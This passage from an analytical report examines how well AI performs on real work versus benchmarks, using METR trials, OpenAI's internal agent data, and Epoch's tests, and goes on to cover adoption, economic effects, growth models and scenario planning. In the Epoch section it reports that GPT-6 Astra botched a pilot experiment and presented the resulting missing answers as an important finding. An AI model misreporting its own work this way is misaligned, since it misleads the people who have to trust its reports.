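METR tested usefulness directly in a trial from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed jobs they needed to do on their own projects, mostly an hour or two long. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each job. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The best models of the time had a 50% horizon of about an hour, so a reader of the benchmark would have expected them to help with many of these jobs. The developers also believed that AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

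That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and over 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task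 had taken.

The developers and tasks missing from the trial were mostly those that stood to gain the most from AI, so the true speedup was probably larger than the trial measured. METR thinks AI was likely helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Bowley wrote partly to correct posts that had reported the 18% as a finding.

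### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

If people won't work without AI, researchers can still measure how often it succeeds at the tasks people give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, does this for the company's own research staff. An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks staff gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving these out could make the reported success rate quite different from the true one. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

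Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. (The hours are estimates of how long a person would take. Fortune (2026) misreported them as the time the agents took.) Agents did very little of the high-level planning.

In November OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, using an updated method, and this time it gave the share of tasks that agents completed with no human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the main figures:

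| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task mattered as much as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

Researchers also changed what they delegated during the year, as OpenAI cautions, and this alone could move the averages. Suppose 30% of delegated tasks are monitoring and 70% are serving code. With the success rates above, the average is 41%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the share of monitoring to 60%, the average rises to 57% with no improvement in the agents. Researchers who come to trust the agents may instead start handing over harder problems, which would hide some of the improvement.

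OpenAI's staff value the agents highly despite the failures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at list prices. In a survey of 101 people that posed a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. Interviewees still complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement, but a 46% success rate can be worth a lot to people who can spot a bad result quickly.

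### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Ramez Naam thinks figures like these discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares two estimates of the longest task AI can complete with 80% success. For the benchmark estimate, Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons. The real-work estimate comes from OpenAI's November report and data that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam then divides one estimate by the other.

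| Benchmark-based estimate | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores matched to the models in use | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress | 111 | 114 |
| Best models on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The last row shows the internal horizons. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing by 177 gives about nine minutes for Google.

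Twelve minutes may seem odd for agents that complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. METR's formula explains most of it. Placing each of OpenAI's two groups at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and running METR's curve through the success rates gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

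Success falls slowly as OpenAI's tasks get longer, from 46% to 35% when the length doubles. Because the curve is so gentle, it reaches 80% only at very short tasks, and a small change in the success rates moves that point a lot. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the October estimate of the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, about 50% longer, while the 50% horizon would barely change.

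The figure of 26.7 hours is also doubtful. The longest horizon METR reported for public models in November was about 27 hours at *50%* success. METR's 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, which would put this model's 80% horizon at about 4.5 to 7 hours. That is 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the multiple of 33 in Naam's table is much more plausible than 133.

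### Objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the index is the wrong measure because it mixes mathematics and other subjects with the software work that fills most of a researcher's day. Using the software score alone makes little difference to the comparison. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's model 166 on the overall index and 164 on software. At Epoch's rough conversion of five points per doubling of the time horizon, that two-point difference shortens the expected horizon by about a quarter and reduces the gap from 33-fold to 25-fold.

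Data from OpenAI and Google may also understate what the best AI can do, because Anthropic may be ahead of them, but its lead is probably too small to close a 33-fold gap. Anthropic has not published comparable figures. It reports that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but "led" means that Claude did most of a task under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. In Lee's figures, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on software and two behind overall. According to Epoch AI, the best scores have risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, which makes three points a lead of less than three months. Closing the gap would take a lead of about 25 points, or nearly two years. Anthropic's unreleased models may well be better than its public ones, but probably not by that much.

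The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR builds its benchmark from tasks that people can do. But a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to make an unworkable idea work, and even the best engineer would fail at that. If a fifth of all requests were like this, a perfect agent would score only 80%. Counting only the possible tasks would then raise the rough October estimates above from 2.2 hours to 4.1 at 50% success, and from 16 minutes to 44 at 80%.

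That still leaves a large gap, and impossible tasks can explain only so much. Agents completed 46% of the shorter tasks, so at most 54% of those were impossible. If the same share of the longer tasks was impossible, agents completed no more than about three-quarters of the possible ones. Their 80% horizon on possible tasks would then be under six hours, even if every shorter task they failed was impossible. OpenAI could estimate how many tasks were impossible by having people attempt a sample of the requests on which agents failed.

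METR and OpenAI may count hours differently, which could explain more of the gap than any of these objections. METR mostly times people who are new to the code, and in the comparison described earlier, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a task would take a colleague who knows the system well, an OpenAI hour represents much more work than a METR hour. Adjusting for that would shrink a 33-fold gap to roughly two- to sevenfold.

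Human help also complicates the count. Researchers step in when they think it will save time, and some of those tasks would have succeeded without help, whereas agents on a benchmark always get to finish. On the other hand, researchers can choose not to delegate work they expect an agent to fail at, which makes the internal success rates higher than they would be on a random sample of research tasks.

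The gap is real, then, but its size depends heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the models.

### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI, which publishes the index, has also tested models on the work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing charts. People graded the results against requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average.

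Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a human had submitted it. Models also tend to meet the easier requirements first. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it, so this kind of mistake takes a lot of work to catch.

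Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though the two were roughly level on Epoch's index. This 17-point gap suggests that the index can miss much of what makes a model useful at work.

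No model passes, partly because of how Epoch runs the test. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always look out of reach, even as models take over more of the work.

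### Is real-work ability growing more slowly?

A gap between tests and real work doesn't by itself weaken the case for exponential growth. If the horizon for real work is always 33 times shorter than the one METR measures, both horizons double at the same rate, and the one for real work is about five doublings behind. At METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling, that is a delay of 18 months. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

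OpenAI's published rates suggest the same. In the rough calculation above, the 80% horizon grew by only about a quarter between March and October, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. If the horizon on real work kept doubling every five months and test horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the gap between them would grow another sevenfold in three years. But five months is still faster than the seven-month doubling time that METR found for its own tasks between 2019 and early 2025.

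Models went from 23% to 80% on the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark in eight months, which multiplied their odds of success by 13. OpenAI's agents went from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, which multiplied their odds by about three. Models may have improved faster on the benchmark because developers targeted that kind of problem, or because some of the answers had leaked into training data.

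Reliability seems to improve slowly too. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* describes tests of agents built on 14 models that three companies released over 18 months. The researchers ran every task five times with the instructions reworded, and introduced faults into the tools the agents used. The agents' capability rose quickly, but their reliability improved only modestly. That fits the small change in OpenAI's 80% horizon, though the study's two benchmarks, one simulating customer service and the other testing general assistance, are not much like AI research.

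These results don't establish how fast AI's ability to do real work is growing. OpenAI's figures cover seven months at one company, and researchers may have been giving the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would make progress look slower than it was. Epoch's top score rose from 65% to 82% within a month, but two rounds of a small test are too few to show a trend.

Benjamin Todd argues that, with a little oversight, AI that could manage multi-week tasks could probably take on projects lasting years, because people can break those projects into pieces of a few weeks or months. If that is right, the length of the longest task AI can manage matters less than how easily someone can check each piece before the next one begins. Checking can take minutes for a program that either runs or crashes, but checking the pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra misread would have required someone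 to look through the individual runs.

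## Adoption and effects on the economy and society

The sixth premise is that as AI becomes able to do real work, people adopt it and society changes. AI companies' revenue and spending have grown roughly exponentially for several years. The number of users can't grow that way for much longer. The measured effect on the US economy is still small.

### Why user numbers level off

The standard model of how a new product spreads is logistic:

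dA/dt = r × A × (1 − A/K)

A is the number of users, t is time, K is the number of people who will ever use the product, and r is the initial growth rate. People often take up a product after seeing others use it, so the number who join each year rises with A. It also depends on the share of potential users who remain, which the bracket measures. While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the number of users grows exponentially. The number who join each year peaks when A reaches half of K, then falls toward zero as A approaches K.

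Suppose 18% of firms use a product and that share grew by 68% over the past year. The table projects the share forward in two ways, one of which is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

| Years from now | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 18% |
| 1 | 30% | 29% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 85% | 57% |
| 4 | 143% | 71% |

More than a billion of the world's roughly eight billion people now use AI, so the number of users can double fewer than three more times. An exponential curve and one that levels off are almost the same after one year, but after four the exponential curve exceeds the world population.

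The ceiling on adoption can also rise over time. ChatGPT took about two months to reach 100 million users and roughly another year to reach 200 million. A logistic curve fitted at that point would have put the ceiling far too low, because ChatGPT has since grown to several times that size.

Use per person has no such limit. If the number of users stopped growing today but average use doubled every year, total use would still double every year. Use per person has a lot of room to grow. A $20 monthly subscription costs about 67 cents a day, while the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October. Agents can also work while their users sleep. The supply of computing power and the amount of extra work worth paying for eventually limit use per person.

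### How many people and firms use AI

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on who is asked. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that about 18% of US firms used AI at the end of 2025. The share grew by 68% in the year to September, before the bureau changed its method. In a separate survey of individuals in November 2025, about 41% said they used generative AI for work. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, conducted around the same time, which found that 69% of businesses used AI.

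The 18% and 69% figures can both be right, because most US firms are very small and a finance chief may count a company as an AI user if a few employees use a chatbot.

Most use is also light. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of US executives, also describes adoption as widespread but shallow.

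One year of 68% growth is too little to show that firm adoption is growing exponentially, since the logistic curve in the table also grew 68% in its first year. The share of people using AI at work can double at most once more. The evidence for exponential growth is strongest for the revenue of frontier AI companies, which by Todd's estimates at least tripled every year from 2024 to early 2026.

Investment data go back further. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. The total rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, or about 33% a year on average, and was on course to double to over $800 billion in 2026. That would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so the companies increasingly rely on outside finance. If the total kept doubling every year,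 it would reach $6.4 trillion in 2029, about a fifth of today's US GDP.

### How one slow task limits the rest

Even heavy use of AI may not raise output much. Suppose that in the town planning office described earlier, each building application takes eight hours of paperwork, which AI can do, and a two-hour site visit, which it can't. If AI does the paperwork k times as fast as the staff, an application takes 2 + 8/k hours.

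| Speed of paperwork | Hours per application | Applications completed, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.008 | 4.98 |

If the AI became ten times faster every year, the office would complete 3.6 times as many applications after one year and 4.8 times as many after two. After that, further speedups would add almost nothing, because the site visits would take up nearly all the time. Economists call the two tasks complements, because more of one is worth little without more of the other.

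The office's maximum gain is one divided by the share of the work that AI can't do, which is 1/0.2, or fivefold. If inspectors could do half of each visit from satellite images, that limit would double to tenfold. Lasting growth therefore depends much more on AI taking over new tasks than on it getting faster at the tasks it already does.

In some fields, more output doesn't help anyone. If the lawyers on both sides of a dispute write twice as much, the judge has twice as much to read, and the court may decide no more cases than before.

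### Furman's estimates for US GDP

The clearest effect of AI on the economy so far comes from building data centres. In November, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated the size of this effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). He used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to compare the economy with and without the AI boom.

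By the third quarter of 2026, US spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But this extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because about three-quarters of the money went on imports, which don't add to US output. The accompanying rise in share prices made people wealthier and more willing to spend. Together, the investment and the rise in share prices had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

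In Furman's model, the effect of the buildout alone is about 0.45% of GDP by the end of 2028 if the extra spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, and about 0.7% if spending keeps rising by half a percent of GDP a year. If the boom ends and the gains in AI shares disappear, growth falls by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Furman stresses that this is just one model.

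An estimate from a year earlier suggested that AI investment had a much larger effect on growth. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*, Furman calculated that US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1% at an annual rate without investment in data centres and information technology. The calculation only subtracted one category of spending from the total. Unlike the 2026 simulation, it didn't account for how much of the equipment was imported or what investors and workers would have done otherwise. It therefore doesn't show that AI was holding up the whole economy, as many readers concluded.

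The 0.3% and 0.6% also leave out what people produce with AI. Building a data centre adds just as much to GDP even if the centre then stands idle. Economists look at productivity to find out whether AI's abilities are changing the economy.

### Is AI raising productivity?

Furman believes AI is starting to raise productivity but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July, Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since late 2019, and that AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total over that period (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?").

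Other economists disagree about whether even that much is visible. Carollo and colleagues find small effects so far and think the recent pickup in productivity mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points to total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. Adjusted for how intensively firms used their staff and machines, it grew 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5%. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that total factor productivity growth had turned negative in 2026.

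Imas originally wrote that the productivity gains researchers found in studies of individual workers and firms were not yet appearing in national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to those statistics, Imas concluded in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains had begun to appear.

Even if the total gain is small, a few companies could have gained a lot. Furman describes three groups of firms. Some are less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use AI and have seen little benefit yet. Most have hardly started. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use AI well and gained a great deal. Furman therefore expects productivity to improve as more firms join the last group, even if the models don't improve. However, executives may be overestimating their progress, since Baslandze and colleagues find that measured gains lag behind the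 gains executives perceive.

Furman's best guess is that labour productivity growth will rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Steady growth at any of these rates is exponential. Output per hour would double in 47 years at 1.5%, 28 years at 2.5%, and just over seven years at 10%. The economy was growing exponentially long before AI, so the useful question is whether AI changes the rate.

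### Growth if AI could do everything

Growth models explain why some people do expect 10% or more. A common starting point is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. Doubling the capital while labour stays the same raises output by only 26%, because each worker can make use of only so many machines. In the long run, output per person grows only as fast as technology improves.

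Now suppose that AI and robots can do every job. Building more machines then adds labour as well as capital, so doubling the machines doubles output. If M is the stock of machines and each dollar's worth produces b dollars of output a year, then Y = b × M. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, output grows at the rate

growth = s × b − d

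With b at 0.5, s at 40% and d at 10%, the economy grows 10% a year. If each dollar of machines produced a dollar of output a year instead of 50 cents, growth would be 30%.

Growth can also accelerate. If the machines do research too, a bigger economy improves its technology faster. In the simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 20 years, the next three take 10, 5 and 2.5, and output becomes infinite after 40 years. Infinite output is impossible, so something the model leaves out must stop the acceleration before then.

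These results depend on strong assumptions. AI has to do every job, including physical work. If 1% of the work still needed people and nothing could substitute for it, the planning-office formula would limit output to 100 times its old level. The results also assume that land, energy and minerals don't run short, that governments allow the machines to be used, and that the machines multiply at least as fast as new ideas become harder to find.

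An economy that reached that limit over 20 years would still grow by about 26% a year. Even with bottlenecks, growth could therefore be explosive for a few decades, though not indefinitely. Whether it is depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, which is an input to the growth models, not a prediction from them.

### The "normal technology" debate

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to unfold over decades.

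The electrification of factories offers some historical support. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate Banking Committee that American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s. Electricity didn't overtake steam until around 1920, and the transition wasn't complete until the 1940s. A factory designed around one large steam engine gained little when its owner replaced the engine with an electric motor. Owners had to rearrange the building and the work to get the full benefit.

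Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion happens only as people change how they work. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. GPT-5, which chose a model automatically, then raised that share dramatically. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that earlier technology has already sped up the parts of a job that AI does well, so the bottleneck is now usually something else, such as regulation.

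According to Kahn (2026) in *Welcome to the singularity*, many technology leaders believe instead that AI has begun to drive change faster than people can keep up with. The *AI 2027* scenario depends on the feedback loop described earlier, in which AI speeds up research on AI. Scott Alexander, one of its authors, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned this loop. They replied that better AI can't remove obstacles outside the AI, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

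*Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the assumptions behind slow timelines, asks whether developers can build very advanced AI in a laboratory or whether it has to learn from use in the world. If it has to learn from use, slow adoption will also slow its development. Otherwise, a company could develop AI far beyond anything its customers are used to and then release it all at once. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, raises the more immediate question of how much current models already help people.

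The comparison with electricity also has a weakness as an argument for slow adoption. Factory owners had to buy motors and put up new buildings, whereas a firm can start using a new model within hours and use it to help rewrite its software and train its staff. New companies can build around AI from the start and take customers from older ones that don't. None of this speeds up licensing boards or courts, so AI could spread very quickly in software and slowly in medicine.

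In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026), an AI researcher, is impressed by the technology but expects change to be slow. Lambert thinks the comparison with the industrial revolution fits the scale of the technology but not how people experience it. Most people have not gained tangible new goods from AI, and society has more inertia than it did then. Lambert thinks the transformation could take a century.

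The debate is hard to settle soon because Narayanan and Kapoor expect models to keep improving quickly. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. A large and rapid change in what firms and institutions do would count against it, but the surveys above don't show one yet.

### Testing Altman's claim about value

Altman's third observation was that steady gains in intelligence bring super-exponential gains in value. To test this, we need a measure of intelligence that rises steadily and a measure of value. The best available are Epoch's capability index for intelligence and AI companies' revenue for value, although neither measures quite what Altman meant.

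The top score on the index has risen steadily since late 2024, by about 14 points a year, while revenue growth, by Todd's figures, rose from 4.7-fold in 2025 to an annualised eightfold in early 2026. Revenue therefore multiplied by more for each equal gain in capability, as Altman's claim implies. By early 2026, revenue was also growing faster than training compute.

This is encouraging for investors, but two growth rates are a short record. Part of the growth came from firms adopting abilities that the models already had, so revenue would have risen even if the models had stopped improving. Revenue also differs from value to society because it leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay and includes money spent on projects that turn out to be useless.

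The small effects in today's statistics don't refute Altman's claim, because an exponential can start too small to notice. But if the claim holds and the effects grow eightfold a year, they will soon be easy to see in the data. For example, if AI's use currently adds 0.1% to GDP, its contribution would reach 0.8% after one year, 6.4% after two and 51% after three.

The value of any one task also has a ceiling. Once AI checks building applications without mistakes, a more intelligent model can't check them any better. Value can rise steeply while a model becomes reliable enough to trust and then stop rising. Super-exponential growth therefore requires a continuing supply of new and more valuable tasks.

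### Thresholds and the famous mathematics problems

The effects of AI could become large even if they have been small so far. A model that improves steadily can be of little use until it crosses a threshold, such as becoming reliable enough that its work no longer needs checking, or cheaper than employing a person. If many firms have similar thresholds, they may all adopt it within a short time.

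Mathematics provides the best example. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) examines the 100 open problems mentioned most in mathematicians' papers and finds that 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, by AI or by people working with it. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic resolved on 20 November, working with the company's internal models.

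An older estimate shows how unusual this is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had been resolved with a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, 100 open problems would yield about 0.35 solutions in six months. The actual number was roughly 90 times higher.

Such a burst can happen without a sudden leap in ability. Only complete proofs are counted, so partial progress doesn't appear in the total. Suppose the difficulty of the 100 problems follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and AI solves every problem below its ability level. Its ability starts at 35 and rises by 5 points every six months.

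| Half-year | Ability at the end | Problems solved in the half-year | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 45 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 50 | 34 | 50 |
| 4 | 55 | 34 | 84 |
| 5 | 60 | 14 | 98 |
| 6 | 65 | 2 | 100 |

The AI improved at the same steady rate throughout, but the first three rows alone might suggest exponential growth, and the last three alone a plateau. A real count of 32 in six months could match the third or fourth row, or it could come from an AI whose improvement is speeding up or slowing down.

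The fixed list also limits how far the count can rise. If the number solved doubled to 64 in the next six months, only four problems would remain, so the number of new solutions would then drop sharply however good the models had become.

The number of results also depends on the amount of effort. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that a typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing time on ChatGPT's Pro service, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. At that price, a company can try the whole backlog of open problems at once, and results that mathematicians might have reached over decades arrive together. Part of the burst therefore comes from clearing the backlog, which can happen only once.

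Leech and colleagues also report the number of problems attempted, which such announcements usually omit. OpenAI posed about 4,000, so its model obtained results on about 9% of them, and 63% of those results were full solutions. The success rate for an earlier announcement was 45%, but the rate depends on which problems the company chose, so the difference doesn't show that the model had become worse. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) complains that AI companies don't disclose their failures, and sees no clear boundary between the problems AI can solve and those it can't. Without such a boundary, it is hard to guess how many of the remaining 68 AI could solve.

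The results have had little effect outside mathematics so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expects mathematical progress to advance science and technology eventually, as it has in the past. The effects on mathematicians were almost immediate. Tao wrote in September that even a rumour that someone was working on a problem could set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians now have a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. Doing so would reverse centuries of open science, and the loss would not appear in productivity statistics.

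## Exponential curves as forecasts and as stress tests

Mathematicians must decide how much to share with colleagues before anyone knows whether the burst of AI results will continue. Governments and companies have the same problem with AI as a whole: officials have to write budgets, laws and safety rules now, but the measurements so far can't show whether growth will continue or level off. An exponential curve can still help them, as long as they are clear about whether they are using it as a forecast, a conditional projection or a stress test.

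### Three uses of one curve

At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the longest time horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 270 hours in a year. A forecaster might give this a 60% chance by November 2027. An analyst might say only that it will happen if the doubling time holds. A planner might ask whether a safety policy would still work if it happened.

| | What it asserts | What would refute it | What it is for |
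|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | How likely an outcome is | A record of outcomes that doesn't match the stated probabilities | Deciding what to expect |
| Conditional projection | What follows if a condition holds | The condition holds and the result doesn't follow | Working out what a trend implies |
| Stress-test scenario | An outcome is possible and would be hard on a plan | Proof that the outcome is impossible or contradicts itself | Finding out whether the plan holds up |

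One outcome rarely refutes a forecast, because an event with a 60% chance of happening still has a 40% chance of not happening. Researchers therefore score forecasters over many questions. A common method squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0, so lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster has to average below 0.25 to show any skill.

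The analyst's statement about 270 hours can be wrong only if the arithmetic is, because its condition already contains the result. A projection is more informative about the world when its condition is something else, such as "if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, horizons will keep doubling every 3.6 months". That would be wrong if compute kept growing at that rate and horizons stalled. People often drop the conditions when they repeat projections. Anyone who quotes O'Neill and colleagues' 5,000-fold figure without the condition that the trend continues has turned it into a forecast.

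The fair criticisms of a stress-test scenario are that it couldn't happen, that it wasn't severe enough, or that it tested the wrong thing. The scenario isn't wrong just because the year it covers passes and nothing bad happens.

### How bank supervisors use severe scenarios

Bank supervisors have the most developed version of this practice. Every year the US Federal Reserve publishes a hypothetical recession and estimates how much money each large bank would lose in it. In its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, share prices fall about 58% in nine months, house prices fall 30%, and unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10% by the third quarter of 2027. When it announced the test of 32 banks, the Federal Reserve (2026) stated that the scenarios "are not forecasts". This also applies to the milder baseline scenario, even though it follows the average projections of private forecasters.

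Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of loans and $120 billion of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Its capital ratio is 12%. If the imaginary recession costs it $60 billion in bad loans while it earns $25 billion from the rest of its business, its capital falls to $85 billion, or 8.5% of the original loans. The supervisor can compare that figure with the minimum the bank must hold, without knowing how likely the recession is. The Federal Reserve uses the results to help set how much capital each bank must keep.

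The Federal Reserve generally makes its stress-test scenario harsher when the economy is growing or asset prices have risen, so that the test doesn't encourage banks to run down their defences against losses in good times. A forecaster would usually predict a mild year in the same conditions. For 2026, the Federal Reserve set several financial variables near or within the top third of their permitted ranges. The severity also changes from year to year. The economy shrank by 7.8% in the 2025 scenario and by 4.6% in the 2026 one, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), although unemployment peaked at 10% in both.

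### The OECD's four paths

The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, has applied a similar idea to AI. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) used evidence up to October 2025 to describe four paths that AI progress could take. They reviewed the research, interviewed nine experts and had a larger expert group review the results, and they supplemented this with trend extrapolation. For software tasks, they started from GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes and projected it forward using a separate rule for each path.

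| Path | Rule | 50% time horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then none | about 4.6 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | over a month |

A day here means 24 hours, so 24 days is 576 hours of human work, or about three and a half months of a full-time job. Hobbs and colleagues stop the curves at one month because they think the measure breaks down beyond that.

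On the fastest path, AI matches people on most or all cognitive abilities by 2030. It gets the top score of 5 on seven of the OECD's nine ability scales and 4 on the two for physical manipulation and robotics. The paper compares this path to the fall in the cost of reading DNA, which was faster than exponential between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones.

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% speedup "relatively arbitrary" and calculate the effect of other values. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, AI would reach the same level in 2027. At 3% it would take until 2034, and with no speedup until 2037. Choosing one of these dates as a forecast would require evidence for its speedup value, but planners can use all of them as possible deadlines for having a plan ready.

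The paper assigns no probabilities to the paths, on the grounds that the evidence isn't good enough to rule any of them out. The experts mostly expected an outcome between the "slows" and "continues" paths, though they all thought a wide range was plausible.

### The UK's five scenarios

The UK government published its own set of scenarios in June. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) starts from six "critical uncertainties", each with a scale from 1 to 5: capability, access to models, security, adoption, the effect on jobs, and cooperation between countries. The method dates from 2023, when the team used five uncertainties with two extremes each, giving 32 combinations. The team removed those that made no sense, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose five scenarios. For 2026, the team added the sixth uncertainty and rewrote all the scenarios.

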